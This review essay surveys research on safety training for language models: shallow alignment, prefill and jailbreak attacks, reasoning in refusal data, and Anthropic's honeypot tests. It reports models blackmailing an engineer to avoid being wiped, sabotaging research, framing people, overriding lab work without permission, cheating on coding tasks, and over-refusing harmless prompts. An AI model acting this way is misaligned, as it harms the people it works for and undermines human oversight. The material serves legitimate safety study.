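The importance of openings fits the earlier argument in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful prompts. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of those prompts. Starting its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that rate to 2.1%. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training may only have to make it start one.

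Qi and colleagues then compared the predictions of safety-trained and base models at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed most in the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The probability of a harmful answer shows why this is a problem:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

Suppose the first token of an answer has probability 0.5, and the rest has probability 0.8 given that token. The whole answer then has probability 0.4. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and doesn't change the second, the answer's probability drops to 0.0008. But if anything causes the model to produce the first token, the rest still follows with probability 0.8.

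Ordinary safety data does little to change the second factor, because people don't write responses that begin to give harmful instructions and then refuse. Qi and colleagues made such examples artificially and called them safety recovery examples. Each one joins a harmful prompt, the beginning of a harmful answer and a refusal, and the model trains only on producing the refusal. Half the time the harmful beginning is empty, and otherwise it has a random length from 1 to 100 tokens. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless prompts and the model's original answers to them.

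| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many sampling settings tried | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The improvement extended to attacks that do not supply the start of the answer, and the quality of ordinary answers fell only slightly. However, the table compares the model with itself before the extra training, so some of the gain could come from training on 256 more refusals, whether or not they follow harmful beginnings. Training a copy on the same refusals without the harmful beginnings would measure how much.

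Later studies have tried to explain why training concentrates on early tokens. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that a model learns little from a token it already expects. In supervised training, the size of the gradient on a token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. For example, the gradient would be 0.98 for the first word of a refusal if its probability were 0.02, but only 0.05 for a later word with a probability of 0.95 once the refusal is under way. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a similar explanation.

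Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain. In the two Llama base models they measured, probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled at around 0.5, which would only halve the training signal from later tokens. The explanation therefore accounts for why models would learn more from early tokens, but not why they would learn nothing from later ones.

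The concentration also depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference optimisation with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead uses the concentration by training the model to write an explicit decision that controls the reply that follows.

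A model may still detect harm while it is writing a harmful response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through such a response and reads the model's activations there. It reports that signs of harmfulness in these activations grow clearer as the response gets longer. Lyu and colleagues found that a response can turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal, so they recommend training models to recover at any position. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, accepts that the evidence fits the few-tokens account in selected models but warns that it does not show that later training affects only style.

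Recovery examples, in which a response begins with a short agreeable opening and then refuses, do not solve over-refusal. Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 on such examples, then tested it on harmless versions of its harmful training prompts. It refused 66.9% of them, up from 22.2% before training, even though the training data also included harmless prompts with answers. Recovery examples teach a model to refuse later in a response, but they can still teach it to associate refusal with the harmless parts of a prompt. A developer could try to teach late refusal without over-refusal by replacing the stock refusal in each example with a rationale that names the requested act.

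## Do reasoning models need safety examples that contain reasoning?

The explanations in Kim and Kim's data were part of the answer that the user reads. A reasoning model also writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the problem before answering. Developers who write safety examples for such a model have to decide what the chain of thought should contain, how long it should be, and whether a refusal needs one.

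### Reasoning about written rules

Much of the work on this question builds on deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI used for its first reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, developers had previously used written safety rules only to label or score responses, so models had to work out the rules from examples. The new method teaches the rules directly, in four steps:

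1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give a reasoning model prompts together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and have it write a chain of thought and an answer.
3. Delete the policy from the prompts, filter the responses with a second model that can see the policy, and fine-tune on the rest.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the second model's scores.

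In step 3 the chain of thought still refers to a policy that is no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn what the policy contains to predict the text. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), first posted three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, proposed training models to think about safety before answering.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted disguised harmful prompts better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, and refused fewer harmless prompts. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety data, so the comparison can't show how much the reasoning examples contributed.

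*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) shows more clearly what each stage adds, because it tested the two stages of a similar recipe separately and together on a model that handles both images and text. The share of safe responses to three kinds of attack rose from 43.9% to 90.2% with supervised fine-tuning alone and to 81.6% with reinforcement learning alone. On the attack where reinforcement learning did worst, the two stages together reached 97.0%, compared with 90.5% for supervised fine-tuning alone and 59.5% for reinforcement learning alone. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* also found that two Gemini models with only supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished products on safety tests. Supervised examples therefore seem to account for much of the safety improvement, at least in these models.

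*STAR-1* (2025) describes a set of only 1,000 safety examples that contain reasoning based on written policies. Training on them improved safety by an average of 40.0% across five models and lowered their general reasoning scores by 1.1%. The study's ablations suggest that much of the gain came from the reasoning. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that reasoning from rules alone can make a model too strict, and adds past cases for the model to reason from.

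### Six ways to write a safe response

The most direct comparison of different kinds of reasoning comes from Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates to make 4,000 prompts, then collected six kinds of response:

- **Copied:** DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, responds without extra instructions.
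- **Risk-aware:** a prompt from an earlier project called RealSafe tells DeepSeek-R1 to watch for illegal or unethical requests as it reasons.
- **Revised:** a stricter prompt tells DeepSeek-R1 to assess the risks first, refuse immediately if the request breaks the rules, and not look for another way to fulfil it, even as fiction.
- **Short:** GPT-4o writes a brief chain of thought about whether the request is harmful.
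- **Template:** GPT-4o checks the request against eight fixed categories, such as violence and privacy.
- **None:** the chain of thought is empty, and the answer is always the same one-sentence refusal.

Zhang and colleagues removed unsafe responses using ReasoningShield, a safety classifier that examines both the chain of thought and the answer. They sampled 1,000 of the remaining responses of each kind and added 100 harmless prompts from XSTest to each set, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. They then fine-tuned four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on each set. Three had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's text, and the fourth was Qwen3-14B.

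The table gives averages over the four models. Attack success is for PAIR, the strongest of three tests. In PAIR, another model rewrites a harmful question in response to the target's replies.

| Reasoning in safety examples | Average length (tokens) | Attack success | Over-refusal | Maths and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 76.0% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| Copied | 566 | 63.0% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
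| Risk-aware | 435 | 26.0% | 5.5% | 65.1% |
| Revised | 397 | 13.0% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| Short | 155 | 13.5% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| Template | 176 | 7.0% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| None | 17 | 38.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

Training on safe responses from a stronger model barely helped, even though a safety classifier had approved every one. Training on responses the same model wrote when told to look for risks cut attack success to 26.0%, and revising that prompt halved the rate. Short reasoning and template reasoning worked about as well as reasoning from the revised prompt, with less than half the text. Each attack test has only 50 questions, so the smaller gaps between these last three kinds of reasoning could be due to chance.

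*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports an even worse result from copied reasoning. SafeChain is an existing set of 40,000 examples with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Training Qwen3-8B on it raised the share of harmful answers on one test of harmful requests from 4.5% to 39.0%.

The revised prompt had drawbacks that are only partly visible in the averages. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 63.8% of 500 maths problems before training and 56.4% after training on the revised responses, whereas training on short or template reasoning slightly raised its score. The over-refusal figures may also underestimate how often the models refuse other kinds of harmless prompt, because the 150 test prompts and the 100 harmless training prompts both come from XSTest.

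### Reasoning that rejects the harm but wavers over the framing

To find out why the copied responses worked so badly, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model check them for five risky patterns. In some responses, the reasoning did not identify the request as harmful, considered fulfilling it, or included harmful details. In others, the final answer contradicted the reasoning. The fifth pattern, which they call weak vacillation, looks much less dangerous.

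In weak vacillation, the model clearly rejects the harmful part of the request in its reasoning but hesitates over the harmless framing. For example, if a user asks for bomb-making instructions as a scene in a detective story, the model decides not to give the instructions, then considers writing the scene without them. Keeping a persona or output format that the user demanded also counts.

The safety classifier removed many responses with the other patterns, but the share with weak vacillation, in which the response wavers over the framing, rose from 33% to 66%. A filter can cause such a rise just by removing other responses. For example, if 33 of 100 responses waver and the filter removes 50 of the others, 33 of the remaining 50 waver. The wavering responses contain nothing harmful, so the classifier was unlikely to reject them.

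Zhang and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of 250 examples. One set contained responses that had passed the classifier. Removing every pattern except weak vacillation did not lower attack success, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered it from 45.0% to 21.0%.

This is strong evidence that the wavering responses do damage, but differences in the prompts may explain part of the effect. The researchers selected examples by their responses, which probably changed the mix of prompts too. The cleanest set may contain fewer prompts that ask for a persona, because those prompts give the model more to waver over. Writing a wavering and a firm response to each prompt, then training one model on each set of responses, would remove this confound.

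Zhang and colleagues suggest that wavering examples teach the model to comply partially. A model that learns to write the detective scene but leave out the instructions has learned two habits, and a request disguised in a new way may trigger only the habit of writing what was asked. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Filtering out all five patterns would have kept only 6.6% of the responses, so Zhang and colleagues instead changed the prompt for DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model. They told it not to waver, but also to assess risks first and to begin every refusal with "Sorry". The absence of weak vacillation therefore can't fully explain the revised prompt's advantage.

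The revised prompt's ban on alternatives could also make a model less useful in ways that XSTest doesn't measure. A novelist may want the detective scene and not care about the bomb. OpenAI's safe completions are meant to give such a user the harmless part, but the revised prompt teaches the model to refuse the whole request. Measuring this loss of usefulness would require a test that includes partly harmful requests and gives credit for safely answering the rest.

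### Why a short chain of thought can be enough

Zhang and colleagues compared examples of the short, template and revised responses and found the same basic reasoning steps in each: identifying the request, checking it against rules or ethical principles, and deciding on a response. The longer versions also cover other possibilities, such as a user who is merely curious, but these rarely change the decision.

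A model's first sentence of reasoning can determine whether it refuses. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. Fixing the chain of thought greatly reduced variation in whether the model refused. For prompts where some chains led to refusal and others didn't, they then had the model continue from different opening sentences.

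For one prompt about identity theft, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused every time when its reasoning began with "someone is asking me" how to do it, and nearly always complied when its reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do it. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, the averages over 15 runs were 0.00 and 0.98. The same openings had similar effects on a Qwen model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1. However, another opening with "I'm trying to figure out" scored only 0.18 on the Llama model, so the phrase alone doesn't determine whether the model complies.

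Short and template reasoning may work because they teach the model to begin by assessing the request. That would explain why several hundred extra tokens added so little in Zhang and colleagues' study, which used both of these models. This explanation may not apply to every reasoning model. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model whose training included deliberative alignment, the outcome was settled more gradually over the chain of thought.

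### What happens when refusals contain no reasoning

Examples without reasoning had very different effects on Zhang and colleagues' four models. Attack success in this table is the average of three tests.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Maths and coding before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 63.3% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 34.7% | 47.2% | 44.3% |
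| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 1.3% | 80.0% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 26.7% | 73.5% | 54.4% |

The 7-billion-parameter model learned nothing useful from 1,000 bare refusals. Qwen3-14B became one of the safest models in the study, but its score on programming problems fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its maths scores hardly changed. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 500 maths problems fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, while its programming score rose slightly.

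When a model loses one skill but keeps the other, it seems more likely to be failing to reason on certain kinds of prompt than to have lost ability in general. Lee and colleagues suggest that training a model to think about harmless prompts but not harmful ones may disrupt its reasoning, though neither study tested this. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model trained on refusals without reasoning produced no reasoning when it recognised a harmful request. When it missed the harm, it could reason at length and give a harmful answer.

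Lee and colleagues ran a closer ablation by deleting the reasoning from refusals and keeping everything else the same. They averaged the rates of harmful answers on three tests and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better. For the same 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 43.7% before training, 29.5% after training on refusals with reasoning, and 44.4% after training on refusals without it. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on maths and science problems was 57.8% after training without the reasoning and 77.2% with it. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was an exception on safety, with a slightly better average without the reasoning (27.0% against 29.6%), but removing the reasoning still lowered its accuracy.

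The combined score can hide whether a model failed by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. Lee and colleagues also tested the existing method DirectRefusal, which puts the same fixed text in the chain of thought of every refusal. On one test, it cut Qwen3-1.7B's harmful answers from 36.1% to 5.8% but raised over-refusal from 1.2% to 61.6%, so the combined score barely changed. Deleting the reasoning could therefore have worsened the combined score partly by increasing over-refusal.

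### Amount, teacher and harmless examples

Zhang and colleagues ran their other ablations on the 7-billion-parameter model. Attack success was much lower with 1,000 safety examples than with 100 for every kind of reasoning they tested, while over-refusal rose slightly. Maths and coding scores stayed stable up to 2,000 examples, the largest number they tried.

Adding the 100 harmless examples cut over-refusal from as much as 54.7% to between 6.7% and 12.0%, but raised average attack success from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%. A reasoning model can evidently learn to refuse too much even when every refusal comes with reasoning. These harmless examples were unusually well matched to the test, so a developer whose harmless data is less like users' requests should expect a smaller benefit.

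The choice of teacher model mattered more than Zhang and colleagues' description of a slight influence suggests:

| Kind of reasoning | Teacher model | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0% | 2.7% |
| Copied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0% | 8.0% |
| Revised | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Revised | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Short | GPT-4o | 7.3% | 12.0% |
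| Short | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.7% | 8.0% |

Copied reasoning was the worst kind with either teacher, so the main finding does not depend on DeepSeek-R1. But changing the teacher doubled attack success for both the revised and the short reasoning. No teacher wrote both kinds, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of length and teacher.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a learning rate of 0.000005 gave the best balance of safety and reasoning among the values they tried. A lower rate left attack success much higher, and higher rates harmed both safety and reasoning.

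### Examples that the model writes itself

If the teacher matters so much, a model might learn best from its own reasoning. Lee and colleagues tested this with a method called ThinkSafe. Before each harmful prompt, they tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes a chain of thought and a refusal, and a safety classifier removes any unsafe responses. They fine-tune the model on the remaining responses and on its own answers to harmless prompts. The procedure resembles steps 2 and 3 of deliberative alignment, with a short instruction in place of the policy.

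Lee and colleagues explain the possible advantage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p be the model's own distribution over responses, r the distribution it trains towards, and α the probability that its own response passes the safety filter. Let p⁺ be the model's distribution over only those responses that pass. For any r made up of passing responses:

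KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term doesn't depend on who wrote the examples. The second is zero only if r equals p⁺, so training towards the model's own safe responses produces the smallest possible change.

Suppose a model gives safe response A to a prompt 30% of the time, safe response B 10% of the time, and an unsafe response otherwise. Then α is 0.4, and p⁺ is 75% A and 25% B. Training towards p⁺ gives a divergence of 0.92. A teacher that always writes B gives 2.30, because the model rarely writes B itself.

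With p⁺, 60% of the model's responses are unusable. If the added instruction changes the rates to 60% for A and 30% for B, 90% of responses are usable, and the divergence is only 0.93. In practice, an instruction could distort the responses more than this, so its advantage over a teacher is not guaranteed. The calculation also measures how much the model has to change, not how safe it becomes.

The added instruction was essential. In another run, Lee and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt without it and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing this filter, while one that it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance. The filter therefore mostly kept examples of what the model could already do. After training on them, Qwen3-8B's combined safety score (lower is better) was 21.3%, slightly worse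 than the 19.6% it started with.

Qwen3-8B reached 4.5% with ThinkSafe, while a model trained on the same prompts with the SafePath method reached 11.5%. On the three tests of harmful answers alone, the averages were 5.6% and 14.7%. Accuracy on maths and science problems was nearly the same. However, SafePath trains the model only to begin its reasoning on harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first", so the difference could reflect the amount of reasoning in the examples as much as who wrote it.

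Training two small models on each other's reasoning provides a better test of whether authorship matters. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of accuracy on maths and science problems after training on text from a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 0.5 points after training on its own. The DeepSeek model's safety score improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's reasoning and by 8.0 points with its own, but its accuracy fell with Qwen's reasoning and rose with its own. Self-written reasoning therefore preserved the models' abilities better, but it did not always improve safety the most. *Beyond SFT* (2025) similarly reports that safety data from DeepSeek models transferred poorly to a model with a different structure.

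ThinkSafe's lead over other published methods is harder to judge because Lee and colleagues retrained those methods themselves using LoRA, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. This lighter training may have produced much weaker versions of the competing methods. Lee and colleagues' STAR-1 version of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model refused 2.4% of safe XSTest prompts, while Zhang and colleagues measured 34.0% for the released STAR-1 model of the same size.

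### When the harm is not stated in the prompt

In all these attack tests, the prompt contained the harmful request, even if disguised. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that end in a neutral question and whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines several pieces of information.

One study tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests, scoring a response as unsafe only if it completely fulfilled the request. When the request was explicit and the prompt short, all the responses were safe. When the request was split into pieces and the models had to infer it, an average of 55% were safe, and this fell to 42% when the pieces were spread through a text of 64,000 tokens. Models could usually combine the pieces. For example, GPT-OSS-20B worked out harmless goals split up in the same way at least 95% of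 the time.

Safety training for reasoning models helped only partly. Fu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with versions trained using SafePath and STAR-1.

| Model | Unsafe: explicit request | Unsafe: inferred request | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28% | 66% | 1.6% |
| SafePath | 0% | 18% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 0% | 45% | 36.4% |

SafePath and STAR-1 both look perfect on explicitly harmful requests, but SafePath does much better when the model has to infer the harm. SafePath's examples teach only one sentence of reasoning, while STAR-1's contain full reasoning about written policies. The two datasets also differ in size and source, so this result doesn't show that less reasoning is better, but it also doesn't support the idea that longer examples prepare a model for harm it has to infer.

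More reasoning when answering did help. When Fu and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of safe responses to inferred requests in the longest texts rose from 12% to 63%. At low effort, the most common failure in a smaller model's chains of thought was combining the pieces without identifying the result as harmful. High effort reduced this failure from 72.7% of responses to 13.0%.

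Short reasoning may therefore be enough only when the harm is visible from the start. A model trained to judge a request in the first few sentences of its reasoning could approve a neutrally worded question before that reasoning identifies the question's purpose. Researchers could check this by training models on each of Zhang and colleagues' six kinds of data and testing them on requests whose harm must be inferred.

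## Does practice in giving ethical advice make a model act better on its own?

Most of the tests so far score what a model writes when someone asks it for something harmful. An AI agent that reads files, sends emails and runs programs can also do harm that nobody requested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training data that prevents such harm in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They found that training Claude on a small set of conversations in which it advises a user about an ethical dilemma greatly improved how it acted when it faced a dilemma itself.

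### Tests that offer an unethical shortcut

The study's main tests are honeypot evaluations, fictional situations that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. In one, the model handles an organisation's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can blackmail him or let the wipe go ahead. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

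Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests. Some models had much higher rates on blackmail alone. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for these failures:

- Safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Training for other abilities had generalised badly.
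- Safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of chat without tools, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about scheming AIs.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that safety training shaped the Claude character more than the model as a whole. Better safety data also reduced the failures, and reinforcement learning reduced them further.

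This evidence counts against the idea that safety training rewarded blackmail, but it is a weak test of whether training for other abilities generalised badly. The reinforcement learning run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it left out most of the training that could have had that effect. A successful remedy also doesn't identify the cause, since good safety data might correct a behaviour whatever its origin.

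### From 22% to 1%

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training on situations much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival AI's work. The researchers sampled responses, used a judge model to remove any in which the AI acted unethically, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest. This reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

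Selecting responses with Anthropic's preference model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at evaluating how an agent should behave.

They then changed how the model wrote its responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt before sampling and deleting it before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly within society's rules and oppose deception. If a rule seemed unjust, the model was to argue against it but leave the decision to humans. These responses discussed ethics and values more often, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

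In the advice dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. In each conversation, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude gave advice and did not have to act or use tools.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, correct action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots, best added instruction | 30 million tokens | 3% |
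| The same method with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice data matched the largest honeypot dataset with about 1/28 as much text. The study's introduction reports a rate of zero after advice training, but its ablations imply about 1%.

No example in these datasets contained a chain of thought. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" here to mean the explanation that the user reads. These results are therefore evidence about the content of answers more than about the hidden reasoning that Zhang and colleagues compared.

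### How Claude wrote the advice

Claude Sonnet 4 produced the advice data in six steps. The steps rely on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should think and behave. The researchers chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
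2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as settling a copyright dispute about AI-generated work.
3. Draft the user's prompt.
4. Review the prompt and improve it, for example by making it sound more like a real person.
5. Write a response with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Reread the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to follow it as closely as possible.

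Leaving out step 4 raised the misalignment rate to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6, the final rewriting of the advice, raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Practice in giving advice therefore did very little by itself, and nearly all the benefit depended on the rewriting.

In one randomly chosen example, the user designs cyber defences for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, but recent attacks have moved faster than staff can respond. The user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number because the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It then asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting the system take easily reversible measures immediately while people approve riskier ones.

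This conversation is about how much an automated system should do without human approval. That is also an issue in the honeypot tests, although the conversation contains no blackmail or threatened shutdown. The overlap was partly deliberate. Before generating prompts, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked which principles in the constitution were relevant. So although the advice data looks very different from the tests, the principles it teaches are closer to those the tests involve.

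### Do the reasons matter more than the actions?

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that reasons matter more than actions. The best evidence is the drop from 15% to 3%, because both honeypot datasets used variants of the same scenarios and contained only responses that avoided the unethical option. The starting model and the tests were also the same. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset to check whether the number of examples explained the gap, and got similar results.

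That control doesn't equalise the length of the responses, and the added instruction changed much more than the reasons in them. It also covered behaviour, telling the model to be open, speak up about unjust rules and defer to people. In a published sample written with the instruction, an AI refuses to falsify performance data, then plans to finish its urgent work, document the situation, object to the flawed criteria and look for proper channels. The example teaches what to do instead of cheating as well as why cheating is wrong.

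The plain responses contain reasons too. In one sample written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged ships refuses to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. The two datasets differ in how much the AI deliberates and what it considers, not in whether it gives reasons.

The plain data may also have worked badly because it contained little that was new to the model. Lee and colleagues saw the same problem with safe responses that a model wrote without added instructions. If Sonnet 4 already avoided the bait in 78% of the training scenarios, as it did in the tests, training it towards its own acceptable responses would change it by only −log 0.78, or about 0.25, on the previous section's measure of divergence. An added instruction produces responses that the model would rarely write unprompted, so the model has more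 to learn from them, whether or not they contain better reasons.

Another variant fits this explanation. The researchers placed an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses and kept it there during training. By their account, this lowered the misalignment rate further, because the instruction on its own makes bad behaviour more likely. Adding it increases the contrast between the prompt and the response, even if the response stays the same.

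The filter may also have made the two datasets differ in how hard their scenarios were. Without the added instruction, the model presumably gave in most often in the most tempting scenarios, so the filter would have removed many of those. With the instruction, more of them would have remained. The dataset made with the instruction could therefore contain harder scenarios as well as better responses. Cutting both datasets to 8,000 transcripts would not correct this unless both kept the same scenarios.

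The rewriting step in the advice data has the same weakness as evidence about reasons. It was meant to bring the response closer to the constitution in every respect, so it could have corrected bad advice, changed the tone, added considerations or removed stock phrases. The drop from 19% to 1% shows that the quality of the response matters a lot, but not which of these changes caused the drop.

Comparing the two kinds of prompt reveals a gap in the design:

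| Training prompts | Responses written with an added instruction | Responses also rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 3% | Not reported |
| Advice | 19% | 1% |

With only an added instruction, honeypots worked much better than advice, although they also supplied far more text. Advice worked better only after its responses were rewritten. If rewritten honeypots worked equally well with 3 million tokens, then the rewriting, not the change from acting to advising, would explain why such a small advice dataset was enough. Anthropic's shorter account describes the 3% result as coming from rewritten responses, but the longer one attributes it to the added instruction, so it doesn't establish how well rewritten honeypots work.

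Kim and Kim came closer to isolating the effect of reasons by removing only the explanation from each refusal. The same method would work here. Researchers could delete the deliberation from the best responses, keep the actions, and replace the deleted text with neutral detail of the same length.

### Better behaviour beyond the honeypots

Training directly on honeypots can also make a test less useful, because a low score may mean only that the model has learned to handle that type of situation. Kutasov and colleagues therefore ran an automated alignment assessment, in which an AI auditor looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not improve results on this audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, although its dataset was a tenth of the size of the smaller honeypot set.

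This is the strongest evidence for the advice data, since even a suspiciously well-matched dataset probably wouldn't help with failures it never addressed. But the comparison used an older version of the audit and covered only a few trained models. The gain could also come from the rewriting, which brought the advice closer to a constitution that covers far more than blackmail.

Neither result shows that the model has learned when to act, because an agent that did nothing would also score a perfect zero on the honeypot tests. An agent can also go too far in acting on its ethical views. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory that planned to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. Claude Opus 4.6, whose training included the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, blocked or changed the work without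 permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. A blackmail test would miss this kind of failure, in which the model openly overrides the people in charge, but the study doesn't show that the advice data caused it.

### Tools that the model never needs

Besides using supervised examples as part of the remedy, Kutasov and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning works better with more varied safety environments. An environment is a task with a way of scoring the model's response.

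The original environments covered many topics, but in most of them a user made a harmful request or tried to trick the model, with little or no system prompt. For the varied version, the researchers kept the user's message, added descriptions of tools the model could call, and wrote longer and more diverse system prompts, some of which tried to make the harmful request seem acceptable. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present, so the model still had no practice in acting alone.

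Mixing these environments with the originals made the honeypot scores improve faster during training. The results section describes the gain as "small but significant", but the introduction claims a substantial reduction in misalignment. The safer conclusion is that the scores improved faster, which doesn't necessarily mean they ended up better.

The researchers kept the user's message fixed, which rules out new harmful requests as the explanation. But they changed the tools and the system prompts together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. A factorial design with four sets of environments would separate their effects.

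It also can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of similarity to the tests. Honeypot evaluations give the model tools and a detailed system prompt. If Claude's earlier safety training almost never included tools, the model may have learned to apply its safety habits only when no tools were present. Adding a few unused tools to the training prompts could break that association without any general benefit from variety. Prompts with tools may have been a missing kind of example, as disguised prompts were in some of Jiang and colleagues' training sets.

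### Does varied data help with unfamiliar failures?

Other studies suggest that broad training can help with problems it doesn't directly cover. OpenAI mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning data on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, into a larger training run. The data covered situations in health, education, law, engineering and other fields. The model improved on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice.

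In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own data because OpenAI had not published its environments. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step, and reproduced the main results. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. If they are right about the data, variety can't make up for poor quality, which is consistent with the effect of rewriting the advice.

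Safety training may also limit the damage from other training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more generally. Varied safety training with human feedback was one of three measures that were effective against this broader misalignment.

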